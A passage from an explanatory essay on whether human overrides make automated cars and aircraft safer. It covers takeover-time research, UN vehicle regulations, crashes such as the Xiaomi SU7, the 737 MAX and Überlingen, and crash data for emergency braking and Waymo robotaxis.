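An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the people most at risk. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the slowest drivers are even further behind the average when the task is difficult. A safety rule that allowed 2.7 seconds would give a large share of drivers too little time.

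Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at about 113 km/h in non-urgent situations, sometimes while they were reading. Drivers typically took about four and a half seconds when they weren't reading and six when they were, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Part of that time must be choice, since a driver who sees an empty road has no reason to hurry. The study is therefore a better guide to how long drivers choose to take than to how quickly they could take over.

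*Take Over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared takeover requests given 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A driver who takes over quickly may simply have skipped the fourth step.

Drowsiness is harder to deal with than distraction, because a loud noise will get a phone user's attention but won't make a tired person alert. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the Automated Wheel*, studied 60 drivers in a simulator. Those using automation showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes. Several of the drivers using automation closed their eyes for long periods.

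After the takeover request, many of the tired drivers switched off the automation fairly quickly. But drivers who had been using automation took longer than manual drivers to check their speed, and they were more likely to stay behind a braking vehicle than to overtake it. As in the test-track study, they regained physical control of the car before they regained their understanding of the traffic.

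### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually the hardest part of the job.

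The operator's job includes watching the machine. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war vigilance research, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator's skills also fade with disuse, and because crises are rare, the person who has to step in is out of practice. The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

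Airlines can follow that advice by sending pilots back to the simulator, but nobody has proposed a realistic way to do the same for hundreds of millions of car owners.

Better automation may improve safety less than expected, because drivers may miss a larger share of the failures that remain. If a supervised system fails *f* times per million kilometres, and the driver misses a share *m* of the failures, the number of crashes per million kilometres is *f* × *m*. A hypothetical system that fails 1,000 times per million kilometres, with drivers who miss 1% of the failures, would have 10 crashes. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, it fails 100 times, and a driver travelling at 100 km/h waits an average of 100 hours between failures instead of 10. If boredom and trust then raise the share of missed failures to 10%, there are still 10 crashes.

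Nobody knows whether *m* rises that quickly in practice, but a carmaker that measures only *f* will overstate the benefit of each improvement. The dangerous period is when a system fails too rarely to keep people alert but still too often to go unsupervised. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a human driver who was supposed to take over when the system failed.

### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

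On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, killing three university students. The car had been using a motorway assistance system that steers, changes speed and follows a route under the driver's supervision, so it was a Level 2 system. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted traffic to the opposite side. Xiaomi published this sequence from the car's data a few days later:

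| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver switches on the assistance system; the car is doing 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers and brakes |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier; its last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h |

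The driver took over about one second after the warning, faster than people do in most experiments. The impact came between one and three seconds later. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 116 km/h needs four seconds and 65 metres to stop, so the driver had the final decision but almost no chance of stopping the car before the impact.

Once the system had failed to slow down in good time, a driver who relied on its warning could do little more than reduce the speed of the impact. The earlier warnings suggest some inattention, and an attentive driver might well have seen the roadworks before the car detected them.

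A machine could have done better with the same warning. The system was driving the car at 116 km/h towards a construction site, and the car covered very roughly 60 to 120 metres between the warning and the impact. Full automatic braking, starting 0.2 seconds after the warning, would have stopped the car in about 71 metres. If the car had only 60 metres, braking would have cut its speed to about 50 km/h before the impact. Xiaomi said that the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers.

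On 16 April 2025, China's industry ministry called in about 60 car industry representatives. It told manufacturers to test their driver-assistance systems thoroughly, define the systems' limits and safety responses, inform users properly and stop exaggerating in their advertising. According to press reports, carmakers could no longer advertise such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, or use remote updates to test unfinished software on customers' cars. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for supervised systems, with requirements for monitoring the driver.

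Honest advertising and driver monitoring address overtrust, but they do not stop a system from giving its warning only two seconds before the car would hit a concrete barrier. The standard's tests of the system itself are therefore at least as important.

### Ten seconds, then an automatic stop

Regulators have dealt with the takeover problem most explicitly for Level 3 cars. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in an earlier version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022). Above 60 km/h, the system must now be able to change lanes by itself to stop somewhere safer than the middle of a motorway.

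When the car cannot continue, it issues a "transition demand", which is the regulation's name for a takeover request:

- At the start, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and it switches off films or other entertainment on its built-in screens.
- After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and, if the car is moving, includes vibration or another signal the driver can feel.
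- If the driver has not taken over, the car begins an automatic stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

The system has to keep driving while it waits for the person to take over. If it can anticipate an event, such as a motorway exit, it must ask the person early enough that it could still stop the car by itself before reaching it. Ten seconds of driving followed by braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes at least 374 metres at 100 km/h and about 524 metres at 130 km/h.

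Roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry may give no such notice. The system then makes the request as soon as it detects the problem, and the driver might have much less than ten seconds before reaching it. The regulation therefore requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself if a collision is imminent, with full braking if necessary, rather than rely on the driver to prevent the crash. After a severe failure, the system may begin the automatic stop at once.

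This division of labour is sensible and answers most of the objection from arithmetic. The machine remains responsible for the next few seconds, which gives the person time to prepare for the next few kilometres. If the person does nothing, the car stops. Ten seconds is more than most drivers in the experiments needed to touch the controls, but much less than the 35 to 40 seconds their steering took to settle.

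The car must also check that somebody is available to take over. It looks for at least two signs, such as eye blinks, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot find them, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. In the worst case permitted, a driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could be unavailable for 45 seconds before the request begins. An automatic stop might start ten seconds later. This delay is tolerable only because the system is supposed to drive safely throughout it.

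### An override the car may weaken

The introduction to UN Regulation No. 157 states that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time", but the detailed provisions qualify this.

A driver can override the system's steering by turning the wheel with more than a set force for more than a set time. These thresholds depend partly on whether the driver seems to be looking at the road. The driver can also override the system's speed control by braking harder than the system does. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the system stays on, and the car slows down, keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over. This seems right, because a driver who brakes while using a laptop, for example, is not ready to steer.

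Paragraph 6.3.6 makes an exception to all of these rights. The car may reduce or suppress the driver's input on any control if it has detected that the input creates an imminent risk of collision. The regulation counts a risk as imminent if avoiding the collision would take braking of at least 5 m/s². During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may also delay switching off its automated driving system until the danger has passed.

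The detailed text lets a car weaken or even ignore an override that would cause a crash. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, a manufacturer may choose soft protection, hard protection or neither. Because the text allows this protection but does not require it, two approved cars can respond differently to the same turn of the wheel, and their owners are unlikely to know which kind they have bought.

Inagaki's example of the braking fuel tanker shows a weakness in the exception. As worded, paragraph 6.3.6 allows the system to block the driver's swerve into the next lane without first establishing that staying behind the tanker would be less dangerous. Other provisions require the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, which should lead a careful manufacturer to make that comparison, but it would be better if the exception itself required the comparison.

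### Supervised systems

At Level 2, the driver does not get ten seconds to prepare, because the law treats the driver as already driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems, requires that the driver be able to override the system safely or switch it off at any time. The driver remains responsible for the vehicle throughout. Manufacturers must design the system's actions so that the driver has time to react and intervene safely.

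The regulation's introduction warns, much as Bainbridge did, that the better the system is, the more the driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, to warn a disengaged driver, and to stop if the driver does not respond. It also states that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", which is the failure that caused 21 drivers on the test track to crash.

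How much a driver has to do before the car changes lanes depends on the type of manoeuvre. UNECE distinguishes three:

| Type of manoeuvre | What the driver does | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | Approves the car's proposal | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | Receives notice and may intervene | The car changes lanes |

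The 2024 text mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left the detailed requirements for them blank. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that permit such manoeuvres. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation that considers the technology risky, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that cars will be able to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere, including in towns.

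The change replaces the driver's confirmation with a veto. When a daydreaming driver fails to respond, the car would previously have stayed in its lane. Under the new rule it can change lanes, and the driver remains fully responsible. Evidence on monitoring suggests that drivers daydream more as systems improve, so this is the wrong time to stop asking for confirmation, unless the car can change lanes safely without any supervision. A car that reliable would be ready for approval as an automated driving system, and its maker should then accept the responsibility that comes with that approval.

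### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, such as Japan and the members of the EU. A global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, is a template for others, including the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must start its own process to adopt all or part of the template, or tell the UN forum in writing why it cannot. According to a United Nations notice (2026), No. 185 takes effect on the date set in the regulation itself, except in countries that object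 or opt out.

Both texts hold the system to the standard of a competent human driver, and both distinguish features that need a fallback user to resume control when asked (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an ADSF-1 must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for a minimal risk condition. AUTOCRYPT sells vehicle security software and has an interest in the rules, but its summary agrees with the UN working papers on this point.

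The distinction is more useful than a general promise of human control because the manufacturer must declare whether the car's safety depends on a person. Some draft text for the official guidance implied that an ADSF-2 could meet a lower standard for stopping because a fallback user might be there. The engineering body SAE proposed a correction, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A car with an ADSF-2 may well have people on board, but the feature must not rely on them, and both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

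The new framework also gives less weight to the driver's override than No. 157 did. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, cites disabling the manual controls while the system is active as an example of a safeguard against misuse. This would prevent a child from steering the car by grabbing the wheel, but it would also prevent an adult from intervening after seeing something the car has missed.

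Gaps remain in the handover rules, judging by the amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted in autumn 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises them. Among other things, the sponsors want:

- an ADSF-1 to bring the car to a stop, instead of handing over, when there is too little time for a safe transition;
- the car to suspend its own entertainment when a handover begins, and to strengthen its warnings if the user does not re-engage;
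- the system to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and to increase it again if the car starts to behave unsafely;
- a user to count as "suitably engaged" only if they are physically able to reach the controls and have shown an appropriate response to the transition.

The last requirement is a modest attempt to test the person's understanding as well as their posture. It is a good idea, although the car would have to decide which responses are appropriate.

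Another proposal covers users who want to drive when the car has not asked them to. For an ADSF-2, the system would begin the handover only if it determined that the user was available to take the driver's role. The sponsors worry that readers could take the current wording to require the car to start a handover whenever the user asks. If UN members accept the proposal, the system will determine whether a person is fit to override it. Anyone who regards the override as a right will be uncomfortable with that, but without the check, a passenger who has just woken up could take the wheel at 130 km/h.

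The working group for the next phase first meets on 7 December 2026 in The Hague and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### When the person's decision is real

Whether a person can make the final decision depends on how much time they have and what they were doing beforehand. The boundaries below are approximate and may vary with a driver's drowsiness or age.

| Time before harm | Who can use a final decision | Typical decisions |
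|---|---|---|
| Less than about 1.5 seconds | Almost nobody | Emergency braking, a swerve |
| About 1.5 to 5 seconds | A driver who is already watching and understands the scene | Braking for a hazard the car has missed |
| About 5 to 10 seconds | An attentive driver, and some fallback users if the response is simple | Slowing down, staying in lane |
| About 10 seconds to a minute | Most fallback users who are awake, provided that the car keeps driving safely meanwhile | Resuming control before roadworks or an exit |
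| Several minutes or more | Anyone on board | Changing the route, asking the car to stop |

In the first row, a person has the final decision only formally. A driver may be lucky or already have a foot on the brake, but a designer cannot base a safety case on either. Supervised systems cause the most trouble in the second row. The law is written for an alert driver, but the automation tends to make drivers less alert, and the equipment cannot reliably detect when this has happened.

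A fallback user who has about ten seconds or more can make a real decision about whether to take over, but only if the car can stop by itself when they don't. If the only alternative is a crash, they are compelled to take over and are probably under too much pressure to think.

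## Does a human override make a machine safer?

A person who has enough time to overrule a machine may still be wrong. An override makes a system safer only if people prevent more harm by correcting the machine's mistakes than they cause by interfering when it is working properly. The table shows the four possible combinations.

| | Machine is right | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human is right | Agreement: the override makes no difference | Correction: the override prevents harm |
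| Human is wrong | Interference: the override causes harm | Shared error: the override is unlikely to help |

A driver who accelerates to cancel needless braking for a steel plate corrects the machine, while one who hits the accelerator instead of the brake and cancels necessary braking interferes with it. The Uber crash in Tempe was a shared error, because the software did not brake for the pedestrian and the human driver was not watching the road.

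Let *q* be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong, *c* the probability that the human corrects a wrong action, and *s* the probability that the human spoils a right one. If a correction does as much good as an interference does harm, the override is worth having when *qc* > (1 − *q*)*s*, or

*c*/*s* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If the machine is wrong once in 10 actions, an override makes it safer only if people are more than 9 times as likely to intervene when it is wrong as when it is right. If it is wrong once in 1,000, they must be more than 999 times as likely. People who hardly ever touch the controls can meet that requirement. For example, a pilot who overrides half of the wrong actions and only one in 10,000 right actions is 5,000 times as likely to intervene when the machine is wrong. The earlier off-switch example left out this possibility because the human had the same error rate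 in both situations. An override on a very reliable machine can still be useful if people rarely use it by accident or on a whim.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers process the pilot's control movements and send electrical signals to the surfaces that steer the aircraft, so they can limit what the pilot's input does. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. Airbus extended automatic protection to all the critical limits of this envelope, largely with the A320 in 1988 (Airbus, *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection*, 2023).

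In normal operation, an Airbus pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back cannot stall the aircraft or load its structure beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* calls these limits "hard" and contrasts them with Boeing's stated principle that the pilot is the final authority. On fly-by-wire Boeings, beginning with the 777, the crew gets warnings and feels more resistance near the limits but can exceed them in an emergency, according to Airways. This matches Inagaki and Sheridan's distinction between hard and soft protection.

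Pilots who prefer soft limits usually give the example of an aircraft about to hit a mountain. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked for a pilots' association, argued in Aviation Today (1999) that pulling more than 3.8 g may damage an aircraft, but less than hitting a mountain would. A China Airlines crew exceeded that load in 1985, after they lost control of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific and it fell about 30,000 feet. They recovered with a pull of about 5 g, and the aircraft landed safely, though badly damaged.

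But hard limits also have an advantage in the same emergency. An Airbus pilot can pull fully back at once without worrying about a stall, while a pilot without that protection has to find the limit by feel. The hard limit prevents the pilot from using some performance at the extreme but makes the remaining performance easier to use. It is hard to tell from accident rates which effect is larger, because Airbus and Boeing fleets also differ in age, routes and crews.

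Even hard limits disappear in a backup mode called direct law, according to Flight Deck Friend. The crew cannot select this mode manually, but pilots can sometimes disable the protections by switching off the units that supply the computers with data. In November 2014, frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao caused the computers to push the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew regained full control by switching off part of the air-data system. Their override corrected the computers' error, but it required knowledge that few car owners would have about their cars.

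Official investigators have described serious failures of both human and machine authority:

| Event | Who was right | Whose choice took effect | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, 2008 | The pilots | The machine's, briefly | 0 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The pilots | The machine's | 346 |
| Überlingen, 2002 | The collision-avoidance system | The controller's | 71 |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | The captain and the ground-warning system | The co-pilot's | 150 |

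Counting deaths would not show who should have final authority. Investigators write reports about crashes, but there may be no public record of the times a pilot corrected a computer or a computer prevented a stall.

### When the computers were wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false values. Some were for the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls if this angle becomes too large. According to the official report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight computers responded to the false values two minutes later by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

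The captain had good reason to distrust the computers. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* recounts that the crew received warnings of both a stall and excessive speed, which usually have opposite causes. But the pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, and FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' finding that this was enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. An override could hardly have helped those passengers, but it was more useful afterwards, when the pilots had to make an emergency landing in an aircraft they no longer trusted.

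The investigators found that the algorithm could not handle several false spikes in quick succession. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm. Even a fault that rare justifies giving the crew a way to override the limits, though not removing them altogether.

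The 737 MAX crashes involved software called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack. If the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, it could activate again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and the pilots' manual did not describe it.

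False sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people. Boeing traditionally gave pilots the final decision, and these pilots could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The next crew repeatedly trimmed the nose up with the electric switches on the control column, but did not cut the power. The Ethiopian crew did cut it, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

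The US National Transportation Safety Board criticized Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly and quickly. Boeing had tested unintended MCAS commands in a simulator without the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. In a real failure, the crew had to deal with those alarms while working out that a system they might never have heard of was moving the tail. In the formula, *c* was much lower than Boeing had assumed.

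Boeing's changes to MCAS left pilots in charge but made it easier for them to correct the system. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. An override is much more dependable if a person can use it without first diagnosing the fault.

### When people were wrong

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will be closest, and warns the crew about traffic. If a collision still seems possible about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it instructs the crew to climb or descend. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate so that their instructions are opposite. On most aircraft the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre, so TCAS has authority only if the rules require pilots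 to obey it.

Those rules were unclear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Switzerland, working alone with part of the alarm system switched off for maintenance, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

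The Tupolev's descent would probably have been safe if the Boeing had stayed level or climbed. It was fatal because the Boeing's crew were following a TCAS instruction to descend, which was coordinated with an instruction for the Tupolev to climb. The controller did not know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. A person who overrules one of two coordinated machines may therefore cause a collision by making a choice that would have been reasonable if the other machine had not existed.

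German investigators blamed air traffic control's late reaction, the Tupolev crew's decision, and contradictory international rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization then clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This rule lets pilots override TCAS if, for example, a mountain is in the way, but it doesn't let controllers override it, because their information is less up to date.

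French investigators found that the co-pilot deliberately caused the Germanwings crash of 24 March 2015. He locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The Airbus's hard limits did not help because they prevent a loss of control, and the co-pilot was in full control. The ground-warning system sounded an alarm but could not steer the plane away from the ground.

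After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted strong cockpit doors that a person inside could keep locked. This gave the final decision to whoever was in the cockpit, on the assumption that any attacker would be outside. An automatic system that pulled up before the mountain might have saved the passengers, but only if the co-pilot could not switch it off. Such a system would also prevent honest pilots from correcting a machine's error, as the Lufthansa crew needed to, and it is difficult to design an override that works for everyone except a pilot who wants to crash.

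### Machines that rescue pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), already in use on fighter jets, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It continually compares the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery with a digital map of the terrain. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It waits until almost no time is left to avoid disturbing pilots who are flying low on purpose. In its first rescue, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

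Defence Blog notes that Auto GCAS works even if the pilot is unconscious, but that a pilot who is able to act can override it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived because the system recovered the aircraft. Nobody on board could have used the override, so it did not affect the outcome.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to the page, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. That is an excellent record, although at 95% confidence it is compatible with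 a true failure rate of up to about one in 560.

Auto GCAS is a good model for dividing authority because it activates so late that it rarely conflicts with what the pilot intends. Ten seconds before impact, a pilot may have a plan that the computer cannot take into account. In the last second or so, a pilot who has not pulled up has almost certainly lost track of the ground or lost consciousness, and the few who have not can use the override.

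Once activated, Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands. A pilot or passenger can start it with one button, and it can start by itself after a prolonged emergency descent, according to The Air Current. It was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, a date Garmin confirmed in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. It landed safely near Denver with two pilots and no passengers aboard.

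The automated radio messages said that the pilot was incapacitated, but this was untrue. According to the operator's account in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, both pilots were capable of flying and deliberately left the system in control as a "conservative judgment". The landing shows that Autoland can work in a real emergency, and that pilots with an override may sensibly decline to use it. Because the pilots and the system agreed, we can't tell from this case what would have happened if they had disagreed.

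### Emergency braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking is the most common machine intervention in cars. The largest study of its effect on crashes is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government run by the non-profit research organization MITRE. The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states.

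The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they compared crashes that braking should prevent with control crashes that it should not affect. Suppose cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 control crashes, and cars with it do so 510 times. The estimated reduction is then 49%, which assumes that the control crashes reflect each group's exposure to traffic.

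The actual reduction was 49.1% for all crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, and 55.3% for those with moderate or worse injuries. The reduction for all such crashes rose from 44% with older systems to 53% with newer ones. Systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5%. A follow-up, MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, looks at how performance varies with the driver, road and weather, but does not estimate overall effectiveness.

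These results support having the braking system, but not necessarily letting it overrule the driver. Every car with automatic braking in the study also had a collision warning, so some drivers may have braked in response to the warning before the system did. PARTS also knew only whether the car left the factory with the system, not whether it was on when the car crashed. If some drivers had turned it off, the benefit when it is on should be larger than the measured benefit.

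False braking is harder to measure. The US braking standard includes two false-activation tests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). One uses the steel plate mentioned earlier, and the other has the car pass between two parked vehicles. A car could pass both tests and still brake needlessly once every 50,000 kilometres because of a shadow or a bridge.

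Data from ordinary driving are more informative. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency braking system that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto installed in hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Over more than a billion kilometres, it braked correctly more than 100 times for every false activation. Accident-free mileage was 35% higher than with the company's older, rule-based system. The ratio of correct to false activations is far better than in the earlier illustrative model of lane changes, but emergency braking is an easier task, since the system acts only when a collision seems imminent.

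*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), whose researchers all work for Li Auto, identifies a serious problem in deciding which activations of an emergency braking system were correct. Once the car or the driver has intervened, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and engineers often rely on their own judgement.

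The UN rule allows drivers to cancel automatic braking by flooring the accelerator, known as kick-down. With 100 correct activations for every false one, this override cancels more false braking than correct braking only if drivers are more than 100 times as likely to cancel a false activation as a correct one. The ratio needed to make the car safer is probably higher, because cancelling correct braking often causes a crash, while false braking usually causes only a fright. Drivers may still meet it, since few people floor the accelerator when they are about to hit something. The main exception is drivers who mistake the accelerator for the brake.

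In a city bus, needless hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) developed a method for finding false activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in recorded bus data. A braking threshold that is right for a car with four belted occupants may be wrong for a crowded bus, so the case for letting the driver cancel the braking is stronger on a bus.

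### The crash record of cars without a driver

Driverless taxis remove the on-board override altogether. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
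| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that operators must file with the US road safety agency. They include crashes in which the other driver was at fault. For human drivers, Waymo's researchers used police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, and then made the comparison fairer in several ways:

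- They left out motorways, where Waymo had driven few miles.
- They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
- They increased the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
- They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100.

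An independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's minor incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Results varied a lot between cities, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few miles to analyse.

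*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected the main criticisms before the IIHS study appeared. One was that Waymo mostly drives on streets with low speed limits. This is a good reason not to apply the results to motorways, but it does not invalidate the comparison, because the human figures exclude motorways too.

A better objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined fairly serious crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that 28.1% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 65.6% for human drivers. When the driverless car had people on board, the share was 43.8%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference.

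By a rough calculation, if Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion as Jang's figures, from 28.1 to 43.8, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would reduce the difference to about 59%, but that is a very pessimistic assumption because many people do fail to report crashes. Waymo also replies, persuasively, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82% without any correction for unreported crashes.

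Fatal crashes are too rare for Waymo's record to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Zipper cites a researcher who divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by its two fatal crashes and got a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. At the average rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 1.6, and two or more would occur by chance almost half the time. The engineer Phil Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles.

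Other criticisms are difficult to answer with the existing data. Waymo changes its software often, so a good average over several years may not describe the version on the road today, and Koopman would restart the count after each major update. The cars can also ask remote staff for help, so the record reflects a machine with some human support. Crash rates also leave out failures without a collision, such as blocking a junction during a power cut or entering a road closure.

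The comparison also lacks the same cars with an ordinary person on board who can overrule them, which is the group that matters most for an override. Some evidence suggests that such a person would have little to correct. Of roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's data, 88 were rear-end collisions. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. A person with a brake pedal can't do much about being hit from behind, and might make it more likely by braking unnecessarily.

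### Do people and machines do better together?

Experiments on human–AI decisions do include the missing comparison. In a typical one, a person sees the machine's answer and then gives the final answer, which is effectively an override. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 such experiments. The pairs did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on which one that was, as these two examples from their analysis show:

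| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

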